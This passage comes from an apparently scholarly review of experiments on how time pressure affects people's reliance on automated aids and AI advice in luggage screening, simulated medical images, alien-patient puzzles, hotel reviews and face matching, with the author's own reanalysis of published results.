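An increase in dependence on the aid would hardly have shown up in sensitivity either, but it would have shown up in the criterion, because someone who copies this aid raises the alarm as readily as it does. In the experiment, the aid shifted the criterion by similar amounts in both groups (p = .58 for the interaction). This is better evidence against a large increase in dependence than the accuracy scores are, although a comparison of 24 people with 21 could have missed a moderate increase.

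### What late answers can explain

Some of the extra misses may have been late answers, which counted as "target absent". Rieger and colleagues do not report how many answers were late, but there may have been many. Their response-time analysis included only correct answers with a key press between 0.75 and 9.25 seconds, and excluded the participant who always let the clock run out on harmless bags. This left 73.7% of all trials, although participants were correct on about 87%. Allowing for the excluded participant, roughly 12% of trials counted as correct without a key press in that range.

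Some of those key presses were probably too fast or too slow. But a trial with no key press could count as correct only if the bag was harmless, and half of the bags were harmless. Up to nearly a quarter of the harmless bags may therefore have received no answer.

On bags with a weapon, far fewer late answers would be enough to explain the extra misses. If the 5-second group ran out of time on a tenth of these bags and the 10-second group on none, the 5-second group caught 94.3% of the targets in the bags they answered (84.9 / 0.9), the same percentage as the 10-second group.

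Late answers could also explain the more conservative criterion, which Rieger and colleagues interpret as hurried people requiring more evidence before answering "target present". If the hurried group also ran out of time on a quarter of the harmless bags, their false alarm rate on the bags they answered would have been 23.3%, and their criterion about −0.43. That is a stronger bias towards "target present" than the unhurried group's −0.24, so the apparent caution may come entirely from the scoring rule.

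The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is stronger. If the same assumed late answers are removed, the hurried group's d' would be about 2.31, compared with 2.68 for the unhurried group by the same calculation. The hurried group was also 4 points less accurate on harmless bags, even though every late answer on those bags counted as correct, which can only have made the drop look smaller.

Even if late answers account for all the extra misses, time pressure still caused them. Someone who has searched for five seconds without finding the knife would probably answer "target absent" if they had to choose. But it is unclear whether time pressure caused the misses because people ran out of time or because they decided to be more cautious.

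### How much of each bag people searched

On average, participants uncovered 47% of the image when there was no target and 27% when there was one, because finding a target ended the search. The bags did not fill the whole image, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

The gap between harmless and dangerous bags was 22.7 points with 10 seconds but only 16.8 points with 5 seconds, mainly because people gave up sooner on harmless bags. The 5-second group searched harmless bags faster, uncovering about 14% of the image per second compared with 9% in the 10-second group, but not fast enough to make up for having half the time.

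The aid had a similar effect. The gap was 22.0 points when people worked alone and 18.0 with the aid, and they again stopped searching harmless bags sooner when they had the aid. The shorter searches are more direct evidence of reduced checking than the final answers, because someone who agrees with an all-clear may have searched the whole bag or hardly any of it.

But a deadline shortens searches even without an aid. If it also made people check the aid less, the aid should shorten searches more in the 5-second group than in the 10-second group. Rieger and colleagues found no such interaction. Participants in both groups seem to have trusted the aid enough to stop searching a little early, and to about the same extent.

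The amount searched is also an imperfect measure of checking. People can drag the window over an area without examining it properly, and they saw the whole image for a fifth of a second before the search began. A short search may also be efficient, since 70% of the targets in each half of the session were in the same quarter of the image. Participants uncovered 26% of the image when the target was in that quarter and 30% when it was elsewhere.

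This regularity in target location gave hurried people a shortcut unrelated to the aid. The 5-second group was 4.8 points more accurate when the target was in its usual quarter, while the 10-second group was equally accurate wherever the target was. Rieger and colleagues suggest that time pressure encouraged a more heuristic search, one guided by a rule of thumb, but this may overinterpret the result. Both groups searched less when the target was in the usual place, so both probably looked there first, and the 10-second group then had time to search the rest.

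The same could happen with an aid. If people only lightly check its alarms and all-clears however fast they work, a deadline can make that habit more harmful without making them rely on the aid more.

### Simulated medical images

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022, in print 2024), Rieger and Manzey used the same uncovering technique in a different task. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other.

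Both experiments gave the same results. Less time reduced sensitivity when people worked alone but not when they had the aid. People searched less under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey took this as a sign that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. Even so, the person and aid together had lower sensitivity than the aid alone, however strong the time pressure.

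The aid protected people both when every image in a block was hurried and when the time pressure changed from one image to the next. People can settle into a routine of accepting the aid's answers in a hurried block, but they have less chance to do so when the pressure keeps changing. The protection therefore does not seem to require a change of strategy lasting a whole block.

Hua and colleagues cite the reduced searching as a sign of increased reliance on the aid, but the findings don't quite establish that time pressure increased this reliance. As in the luggage study, that depends on whether the aid reduced searching more when time was short.

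The sensitivity results can also be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a deadline lowers a person's own accuracy from 85% to 75% and the aid is right 97% of the time.

| Invented person | Advice accepted outright, more time → less time | Joint accuracy, more time → less time |
|---|---|---|
| Always depends heavily on the aid | 80% → 80% | 94.6% → 92.6% |
| Depends on the aid more when hurried | 50% → 80% | 91.0% → 92.6% |

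With the aid, both people do much better under the deadline than they would alone, but both stay below the aid's 97%. The person whose habits never change loses 2 points, compared with 10 without the aid. An experiment might easily miss a loss that small. The aid's protection against the deadline therefore shows that people depended on it when hurried, but not that they depended on it more than usual.

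Even under time pressure, people working with the aid did worse than the aid alone. This conflicts with the most striking early claim, that hurried people matched or outperformed a highly reliable aid. Participants must still have rejected correct advice more often than they caught the aid's mistakes. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a popular article on this pattern, offers several reasons: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, underestimate the system's accuracy, and trust human judgement more. A deadline leaves them less time to act on these tendencies but does not remove them.

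### Why the results conflict with the earlier ones

In the experiments by Rieger, Manzey and Heilmann, an aid removed the harm from time pressure in all but two cases.

| Experiment | Aid | When the advice came | Less time, alone | Less time, with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage, 2020 | High or low reliability | Before inspection | Worse | Worse |
| Luggage, 2020 | High or low reliability | After inspection | Worse | No loss found |
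| Luggage, 2021 | 85% reliable | Before and during inspection | Worse | Worse |
| Medical images, 2022 (two experiments) | Highly reliable | Probably before or during inspection | Worse | No loss found |

None of these experiments reproduced Rice and colleagues' finding that relying more on a highly reliable aid under time pressure was beneficial. Rieger and colleagues (2021) offer three possible reasons for the conflict: their own deadline was milder, their aid was less reliable and their task was easier.

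#### Milder deadlines

A milder deadline is a plausible reason, but the 5-second limit still lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Participants who had it also rated the task as much more rushed than the 10-second group did, and the aid as somewhat less useful (2.7 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.2).

A proper test would shorten the time step by step while keeping the task and the aid the same. Liechty's (2019) dissertation, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, came fairly close, although it was about kinds of aid rather than deadlines. Thirty people looked for a knife in X-ray images shown for 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 seconds. A jumble of other bags then covered the image for half a second, and the participant chose to stop the bag or let it pass. In one block, a red or green frame around the image showed the recommendation of an aid that was 90% reliable.

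People were more sensitive with this aid than without it, but the benefit did not seem to depend on how long they saw the image. Liechty compared no aid, the coloured frame, and a different aid that circled a suspicious area. The data were about twelve times as likely under a model in which the differences between these conditions were the same at every exposure time as under one in which they varied. The benefit disappeared with an aid that was only 60% reliable.

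Copying a 90% reliable aid can help someone who sees a bag for a quarter of a second much more than someone who sees it for three seconds. If the pressure of a very short look were enough to make people rely on an aid, the benefit should have been largest at the shortest exposures. Liechty found that it was not, which is some evidence against the idea that Rieger and colleagues would have found greater dependence if they had given people less time.

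But Liechty limited exposure, not response time, so participants could still take time to decide whether to believe the aid. If overruling an aid takes longer than agreeing with it, a response deadline may increase dependence where a short exposure would not. Liechty's evidence also concerns sensitivity, not agreement with the aid. Severe response deadlines remain a possible explanation, though a weaker one than they first appear to be.

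The same time limit also puts more pressure on a slow searcher than on a fast one. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes that some researchers give everyone the same limit, as Rieger and colleagues did, while others base it on how each participant performs without one. Limits such as 75%, 50% and 25% of each person's usual time would show much more clearly whether dependence on the aid rises only when the pressure is extreme.

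#### A weaker aid and an easier task

The aid in the 2021 luggage study was 85% reliable, compared with 95% in the retention experiment by Rice and colleagues. The task was also fairly easy, and people given 10 seconds and no aid judged about 91% of bags correctly. Participants therefore had little to gain from the aid, and Rieger and colleagues reasonably describe the limited dependence on it as functional.

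Both explanations depend on the gap in accuracy between the aid and the person. A better aid or a harder task widens that gap, so the person gains more by following the aid. The smaller benefit for easy targets in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* fits this well.

The argument holds better for the unhurried group than for the hurried one. People with 5 seconds were much less sensitive than the aid, so they could have gained from using it selectively. In the contingent criterion model, someone with the hurried group's sensitivity is right on about 84% of bags without help. They could reach 91% with this aid if their errors and the aid's are independent. Someone with the unhurried group's sensitivity could improve only from 92% to 95%. The aid could have helped hurried people more than twice as much, yet the study found no sign that it did. A weak aid explains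 why copying it brought no gain, but not why hurried people failed to combine its advice with what they had seen.

The 2020 experiments tested reliability more directly because they included both a better and a worse aid. When advice came first, having less time hurt performance even with the highly reliable aid. That aid may still have fallen short of the 93% needed for a gain in the invented example used for the 2009 results. But it is harder to explain this way why the aid didn't reduce the loss at all, since even an aid below that level should do so if people rely on it substantially.

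The medical-image results fit the explanation better. Hurrying didn't detectably worsen performance for people with the highly reliable aid in that task, but it did for people with the 85% reliable luggage aid. The images, targets and aids all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reliability.

A better aid may not lead to better use of it, either. *Leaving money on the table* reports that people use more useful aids less efficiently, and it predicted this both for more reliable aids and for harder tasks. This supports the early results in one respect. People with more time would waste the most good advice when the aid is very good and the task is hard, so a deadline would have the most room to help under those conditions. The benefit is therefore most likely to be reproduced with a highly reliable aid and well-hidden targets, a combination the 2021 study did not use.

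#### The order of advice

Rieger and Manzey's experiments suggest that the order of advice can make a difference, but the order does not explain the conflict with the earlier work. Rice and colleagues describe their unhurried participants as having more time to evaluate the aid's recommendations, so the advice must have been available while participants were being timed. That is closer to the luggage experiment with advice first, in which the aid gave no protection at all. Yet the early studies' results were closer to those of the design with advice second.

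The medical-image experiments also cast doubt on the 2020 conclusion that an aid reduces the harm only if its advice follows the person's assessment. Participants searched less when they had the aid. Advice that arrives after a search can't shorten it, so they must have had the advice before they finished looking, and it still protected them. The 2020 conclusion probably holds for some tasks and aids but not for others.

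Showing advice first may also make people rely on it more without improving their results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure overrelied on an AI system more when they saw its advice first than with other arrangements, while people without time pressure showed no such difference. If something similar happened in the luggage experiments, hurried people may have accepted more of the aid's advice, both correct and incorrect, with little net effect on their scores. To test this, an experiment would need to randomly assign participants to see the advice before or after they searched, use the same bags and aid throughout, and measure agreement with correct and incorrect advice separately at each time limit.

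## Timers and the timing of AI advice, 2022 to 2024

Human-factors laboratories had studied deadlines by giving small groups of students tasks involving drones or X-rayed bags. Researchers in human-computer interaction later recruited participants through online labour markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, with hundreds of people in some studies. They presented the advice as coming from an AI model, often with an explanation. The tasks also changed, from finding targets to reasoning about written information.

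Many of these studies used soft timers, which count down to zero and then continue into negative numbers without cutting anyone off. This avoids having to score missing answers. But the experimenter doesn't control how long people take, and they may hurry more than the timer requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), people took about 30 seconds to judge a hotel review without a timer, but 20 seconds with a 30-second timer on screen.

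In the experiments below on student grades, alien patients and hotel reviews, 40 to 50% of the advice was wrong or second-best. The advice came from simple statistical models or simulated AI, so the results are weak evidence about how people treat the far more accurate systems of 2026.

### Time to move away from the AI's answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. On one account, people adjust away from that answer, which takes effort, and stop once they reach something plausible. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) tested whether more time would help people move away from an AI's answer.

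Forty-seven Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students with feedback and were told that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases. Its advice was right in only 58% of the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions in cases where a trained participant had good reason to disagree.

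Participants saw the advice first and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in separate blocks. They had to wait for the time to run out before moving on, so they gained nothing by hurrying. On the reversed cases, they rejected the wrong advice 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. The fitted rejection rate rose by one percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the true difference between the shortest and longest limits could be from 1.5 to 27 points.

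In a two-choice task like this, worse judgement alone can raise agreement with wrong advice. But results on the other 28 cases, where the AI was usually right, suggest that people also depended on the AI more. Under the simple model used for the 2009 experiments, disagreement on these cases would have risen from about 10% to nearly 30% at the shortest limit if dependence had stayed the same, but it stayed close to 10% at every limit. The same model gives estimates that people accepted roughly 42% of the advice outright with 10 seconds and 23% with 25 seconds. These figures are rough because about a quarter of the advice on those 28 cases was wrong.

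It is less clear that the extra dependence was a bias. Rastogi and colleagues describe a decision as a product of odds:

final odds = (odds from the person's evidence)^α × (odds from the advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1, and anchoring means β is above 1. Suppose a participant has no prior leaning and believes the AI is right 85% of the time, so its advice carries odds of 5.7 to 1. If their own evidence favours the opposite answer by 8 to 1, they should overrule the AI. With a β of 1.5, the advice would count for 13.5 to 1 and they would follow it. But they would also follow it with a β of 1 if they only had time to gather evidence of 3 to 1 for the opposite answer. Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of anchoring, but their result fits unbiased weighing of weaker evidence just as well.

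Their second experiment tried to put this to use. They proved that if extra time helps only when the AI's confidence is low, the best policy is to spend the minimum allowed time on high-confidence cases and the remaining time on low-confidence ones. They then tested this with 479 people, giving some 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for high-confidence ones. The AI was 60% accurate and lacked three facts that participants could see.

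Overall accuracy hardly differed. Every group with advice scored between 61 and 62%, and so did people working alone with 25 seconds per case. The telling cases are those on which the AI had low confidence and was wrong:

| Group | Time per case | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 s | 61.8% |
| Advice, same time for every case | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
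| Advice, time allotted at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% |
| Advice, more time when confidence was low | 25 s | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 s | 43.8% |

Having 25 seconds instead of 17.5 raised scores by about one point, while the slope from the first experiment would predict a gain of about 7.5. Showing people that the AI had low confidence seems to have raised scores more than the extra time did. With the same 25 seconds, people who saw wrong advice scored 24 points lower than people who saw no advice, a larger difference than the time limits produced in either experiment.

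On cases where the AI's confidence was high, participants given 10 seconds agreed with it less (84%) than groups averaging 17.5 seconds (88%). The first experiment would suggest the opposite. Rastogi and colleagues think the participants given 10 seconds on these cases may have come to distrust the AI because they got extra time only when its confidence was low.

### Time before the advice and time after it

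That study used a single time limit for both inspecting the case and weighing the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave participants spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers separately varied the time before the first answer and the time after the suggestion.

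People were less likely to follow the AI when a deadline shortened the time they had to make the final decision. Shortening the time before the first answer had effects that varied by task and did not consistently increase reliance on the AI.

One possible reason is that a deadline favours the answer people have first, whether the AI's or their own. People who see the advice first need time to find grounds for rejecting it, while people who answer first need time to be persuaded to change their answer. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that participants generally kept their first answers. But McGuire and Bernkopf's participants also answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and they took longer to reject it than to accept it. On that evidence, a short final stage should have increased acceptance, so the explanation is tentative.

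Reviews of this research can obscure the direction of the effect. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, an interview study of emergency medical workers, summarise earlier work as showing that sufficient time after the advice lowers blind adherence to it. People given more time could follow wrong advice less often while following the AI more overall, so this summary should not be read as a finding that more time after advice makes people follow it less overall.

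A timer that covers both stages may produce a small net change even if it affects each stage, because the two effects can oppose each other. This makes the advice-second results in the next study harder to interpret, since its timer allowed 60 seconds for a first answer and 20 more for a final one.

### Prescriptions for alien patients

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Siddharth Swaroop and three colleagues at Harvard, reports two experiments in which people on Prolific played doctors treating aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants needed no medical knowledge. One alien had migraine, thirst, bloating, vomiting and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and tranquillisers treated migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together. Tranquillisers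 were the best medicine because they dealt with four of the observed symptoms, while vitamins were acceptable but dealt with only three. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, such as low blood pressure, which people could check quickly. Some participants saw the advice first, some saw it second, some had no AI, and a "mixed" group got one of these three arrangements at random for each alien.

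Under time pressure, a countdown from 60 seconds appeared with each alien. It turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. A second clock showed the time left in the shift. People could overrun the 60 seconds without penalty, although the best performer in each condition won $3.

In the second experiment, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either with or without the timers. The arrows run from no time pressure to time pressure.

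| Condition | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Advice second | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

With advice first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 points, a significant increase (p = 0.008). This is some of the clearest evidence that a timer makes people follow an imperfect aid when it is wrong. It is less certain that giving advice second protects people. Overreliance rose by only 8 points in that arrangement, but the 10-point difference between the two increases has a standard error of about 8.5 points, based on the published standard errors.

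The study also counted an answer as overreliance when the AI's medicine was merely second-best. A later experiment by the same group, reported in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), used the same puzzles and timers and suggests that this definition matters. The half of participants less prone to overreliance accepted 58% of the second-best recommendations but only 22% of the wrong ones. They seem to have checked that the recommended medicine worked and then stopped looking for a better one.

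Some of the 18-point rise may therefore come from people who settled for an acceptable medicine. The AI's advice was not the best for 40% of aliens, so the rise affected about 7% of all answers. Assuming people would otherwise have found the best medicine in those cases, the average score would have fallen by about 0.07 if all the extra errors were wrong medicines and by 0.04 if all were second-best ones. The actual fall was 0.03, which fits second-best medicines better, though hurried people may also have raised their scores by accepting more of the AI's best recommendations.

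The timer lowered the score of people working alone by 0.15, five times the drop for people who got advice first. Hurried people with advice scored 0.74, above the AI's own 0.70. A random mixture of 0.70 and 0.51 can't reach 0.74, so these people must have been choosing when to follow the AI, and the checkable explanations probably helped. Time pressure still did not raise the score per alien in either arrangement, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the early finding that hurrying improves the joint result.

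Setting a timer and giving advice first looks better if speed counts. At the average times in the table, a hurried doctor who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in a shift and earn 22 points. Without the timer, the same doctor would treat 16 and earn 12. A hurried doctor who saw the advice second would earn about 17. For a clinic with a long queue, some overreliance might be acceptable, unless a wrong prescription does much more harm than a delayed one.

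### When behaviour outlasts the timer

The rise did not appear in the group's first experiment, in which 159 people worked four five-minute shifts with the timers on in every other shift. When the advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without the timers and 0.56 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

People who began without the timers and then worked a timed shift kept working much as they had under pressure when the timers were removed again. The students in Rice and colleagues' study had likewise kept complying with their aid in a later, unhurried session. This carry-over makes the unhurried shifts more like the hurried ones, which shrinks the measured effect of the timers.

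If the timers' effect persisted in full, a comparison of all timed and untimed shifts would show a quarter of the true difference, because only one in four untimed shifts came before any timed shift. Half the participants started with a timed shift, so both of their untimed shifts followed one. The other half had one untimed shift before their first timed shift and one after it.

The first experiment found a 5-point rise, about a quarter of the 18-point rise in the second. Participants with advice first were 9 seconds faster under the timers in the first experiment, also about a quarter of the 35-second difference in the second. The data are too noisy to expect such a close match to one quarter, and carry-over was not complete everywhere. People without AI were 22 seconds faster in timed shifts in the first experiment, about half the difference in the second rather than a quarter.

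The researchers also divided participants into two groups, those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. A participant's group in the first shift predicted their group in the remaining three if the first shift was timed (p = 0.006), but not if it was untimed (p = 0.64). This again suggests that people's habits changed when they first worked with timers.

Many other experiments gave the same people both long and short limits, including those by Rastogi and colleagues, the 2017 drone study and Rieger and Manzey's work with simulated medical images. Carry-over could have weakened the effects in all of them, so a null result from this design is less convincing than one from separate groups. However, separate groups require many more participants, because people differ a great deal in how much they follow an aid, and those differences make the timer's effect harder to detect.

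### Two possible answers or five

The alien puzzles have another advantage over most earlier tasks. In a two-choice task, a person's own mistakes match the aid's, but with several options they may not. If a task has *k* possible answers and people's own errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the formula for the 2009 experiments becomes

acceptance of the aid's errors = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*) / (*k* − 1)

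Here *a* is the share of advice accepted outright and *p* is the person's own accuracy. For the hypothetical person who always accepts 30% of the advice, and whose own accuracy falls from 85% to 65% under a deadline, agreement with wrong advice rises from 40.5% to 54.5% with two options, but only from 32.6% to 36.1% with five, as in the alien puzzle described above. An 18-point rise in a five-option task is therefore hard to explain by worse judgement alone.

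Swaroop and colleagues make the same point informally, noting that people are unlikely to choose, on their own, the same wrong medicine the AI recommended. The argument is weaker for second-best medicines, which made up half of the AI's poor recommendations, because a hurried person who misses the best medicine will often choose the second-best one without help.

The hotel-review experiment shows how much harder a two-choice result is to interpret. Haduong and Smith asked 302 people whether reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. Each person judged eight reviews under the timer. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but in the timed condition it had to come within 30 seconds.

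Under time pressure, people who started with a wrong answer switched less often to correct advice, and people who started with a right answer more often abandoned it for wrong advice. Both changes were significant for participants who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. These explanations were fluent but did not indicate whether the advice was correct, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict.

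Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, but their experiment is better evidence that hurry made people worse at using its advice. One participant did report simply going along with the AI when the timer was running. But if hurry had made people rely on it more, they should have switched to its correct advice more often, and they switched less often. A poorer sense of when to switch would explain both changes.

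### Some people overrely much more than others

The averages in the alien experiments hide two rather different groups of participants. The Harvard researchers split participants at the midpoint of their overreliance rates and found that a person's group in the first half of the shift predicted their group in the second half, with or without the timers. The half who overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half did not beat both.

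This sounds partly circular, because anyone who accepts a lot of bad advice will score badly. But a similar difference appeared when the researchers sorted people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and compared only their scores in the last ten. They also report that overreliers were faster. They give a correlation of −0.04 under time pressure, but a correlation that small cannot be significant at p = 0.0008 with 138 people. The figure is probably a regression slope, so the strength of the link is unclear.

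In a further analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were quicker with advice first. This analysis was exploratory and used only part of the sample, but it suggests that answering first may help some people a lot and only slow the rest down, a difference that an average could hide.

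The 2025 study tried to use these differences. In an experiment with 147 people, Swaroop and colleagues used two puzzles with deliberately wrong advice to place people in the right group 92% of the time. In a second experiment, with 526 people, they withheld the AI's advice from overreliers whenever the AI was "uncertain", which they defined as recommending a wrong medicine. Those overreliers scored 0.03 above the AI's average, while overreliers who always saw advice first scored 0.03 below it. A real system's uncertainty does not match its errors so exactly, so the benefit outside the laboratory would probably be smaller.

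Overreliers also said that they had put in less effort, and in the first of the two experiments they reported feeling significantly less pressure than others under the same timer. They may have cared less about the task, or following the AI may have relieved the time pressure.

Overreliance does not seem to be a fixed trait. Personality questionnaires predicted it inconsistently, and Swaroop and colleagues suspect that it depends on the task, the form of the advice and how willing the person is to engage at the time. Early experience also mattered. In their first experiment, participants saw a random mixture of advice first, advice second and no advice for ten minutes, and the less overreliant half went on to accept 22% of wrong recommendations. In the second, a policy tailored to each person replaced the mixture after only about six minutes, and the less overreliant people under that policy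 accepted 41%. The researchers think the shorter period was too short for everyone to learn to check the AI's answers.

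## Faces and tissue slides judged before and after advice, 2024 to 2026

Two further experiments recorded each person's own answer to every image before showing them the aid's, which makes it easier to tell whether people followed the aid or just happened to agree with it. In one, members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In the other, pathologists estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Both research groups reported that people relied on the aid more when they had less time to look, but neither found a clear rise in how often people gave up correct answers for wrong advice.

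### What a first answer adds

In the first experiment in *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, 74 people judged each pair before and after seeing the aid's answer. They changed their answer on 10.5% of trials, and nearly all of those changes (10.0% of trials) were towards the aid's answer.

Researchers can also use first answers to count how often a person disagreed with the aid, since someone who already agrees has nothing to change. Suppose one person disagrees with the aid on 20 of 100 images and gives in on 8 of them, while another disagrees on 40 and gives in on 16. The second person changes twice as many answers, but both give in to 40% of the advice that contradicts them. In the simple model used for the 2009 experiments, this percentage is *a*, the share of advice that a person accepts outright.

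A time limit can make people's own answers worse, so they disagree with a good aid more often. This alone can double the number of answers they change. To tell whether people have become more willing to follow the aid, researchers need to divide the number of changed answers by the number of disagreements.

### Faces shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua and colleagues recruited 129 US residents online and had each judge 78 pairs of faces, 26 shown for 2 seconds, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and marked the answer as definite, probable or a guess. They then saw the aid's answer next to their own and gave a second answer without seeing the photographs again.

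The limit applied only to viewing time, and people could take as long as they liked over both answers. The experiment therefore shows whether people who have seen less rely more on advice when they have plenty of time to consider it, but not what happens when they run out of time to overrule an aid. In earlier studies without time pressure, people took 5 to 6 seconds on average to judge a pair, so 10 seconds was probably enough for most participants, while 2 seconds was too short for most.

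The aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and participants knew this figure. Its answers came from a real face-recognition network that had classified every pair correctly, but the researchers reversed the answers on the six pairs where the network had come closest to a mistake. At each viewing time, the aid wrongly labelled one pair "same" and another "different".

| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy of final answers | Gain | Answers changed |
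|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

The first column of accuracy figures is calculated from the paper's final scores and its averages of first and final scores. People gained significantly more from the aid with 2 seconds of viewing time than with 10, and changed significantly more answers (both p = .005). At every viewing time, final accuracy was more than 12 points below what people would have scored by accepting all of the aid's answers.

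Hua and colleagues conclude that greater time pressure increased reliance on the aid. They also point out that people's first answers were less accurate after a short look and so differed more often from those of an accurate aid, which gave people more opportunity to change their answers.

### Dividing the changes by the disagreements

The published averages allow a rough check of how much this matters. If the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

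disagreements = *p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *p* is the accuracy of the person's first answers and *r* is the aid's reliability, 0.923. The check also assumes that every change was towards the aid. This is very nearly true, since the paper's counts give 1,651 changes towards the aid and its average rates imply about 1,660 in total.

| Viewing time | Estimated disagreements | Answers changed | Share of disagreements resolved the aid's way |
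|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 39.2% | 17.7% | 45% |
| 5 s | 36.9% | 17.0% | 46% |
| 10 s | 35.1% | 14.8% | 42% |

By this rough calculation, people gave in to the aid in 42% of disagreements after viewing for 10 seconds and in 45% after 2 seconds. The share of answers they changed rose from 14.8% to 17.7%. More than half of that rise came from extra disagreements, because people would have changed 16.5% of their answers after 2 seconds even if they had still given in to 42% of disagreements.

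The larger gain in accuracy after 2 seconds is also mostly arithmetic. People's own accuracy was 4.8 points lower after 2 seconds than after 10. If they had adopted the same aid's answer in 42% of disagreements in both conditions, advice would have cut that gap to 58% of its size, or 2.8 points. The actual gap in final accuracy was 2.2 points. The same arithmetic may explain part of the protection in Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment where advice came second.

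People's errors were correlated with the aid's. On the six pairs where the aid was wrong, people's first answers were right only about 44% of the time, going by the paper's counts of changed answers, compared with 65% overall. The pairs the network came closest to misjudging were also hard for people. Allowing for this correlation raises the shares to roughly 47% after 10 seconds and 49% after 2. The rise from 10 seconds to 2 is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how much the accuracy of first answers on those six pairs varied with viewing time. It may be real, but it is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

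### Why so small a rise?

People's confidence may explain why the rise was so small. On pairs where the aid was right, participants switched to its answer on 30% of trials after a guess, 16% after a probable answer and 7% after a definite one. Part of this difference arises because guesses were wrong more often. But as a share of the estimated number of wrong first answers, the switches still come to roughly 70% for guesses, 45% for probable answers and 25% for definite ones.

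So people did weigh the advice against how sure they felt. If a 2-second look had made them feel much less sure, they should have given in more. Hua and colleagues describe confidence as relatively similar across the three viewing times, although accuracy fell. Perhaps people who saw a pair for 2 seconds did not realise how much worse their judgement was. Most had no way to find out, because they were not told which answers were right.

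Their confidence was a poor guide, since even their definite first answers were correct only 74% of the time, well below the reliability they knew the aid had. The aid was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, but people kept their own answer in about half of all disagreements. This underuse was present at every viewing time, and a change of a few points in willingness to follow the aid is minor by comparison.

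### Wrong advice about faces

When the aid is wrong about a pair, only people whose first answer was right disagree with it. The fall in accuracy on these pairs, divided by initial accuracy, is therefore the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's wrong answer. This share was 44.4% after 2 seconds, 45.3% after 5 seconds and 31.1% after 10 seconds.

These figures suggest a larger effect of time than the calculation for all pairs. However, Hua and colleagues found no significant difference between viewing times in how many percentage points accuracy fell (p = .29). People who saw the faces for only 2 seconds started with fewer correct answers, so comparing percentage points can hide a greater willingness to abandon correct answers.

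There is too little data to settle the matter. Each person received two wrong recommendations at each viewing time, and first answers were right about 44% of the time, so each percentage rests on roughly 115 answers. The 13-point difference between 2 and 10 seconds has a standard error of about 6 points, even ignoring that the same people contributed to both. The difference is suggestive, but it was singled out only after the planned test had found nothing. The experiment can't show that time pressure leaves overreliance unchanged, and Hua and colleagues don't claim that it does. They call for a longer test in which the aid makes more errors.

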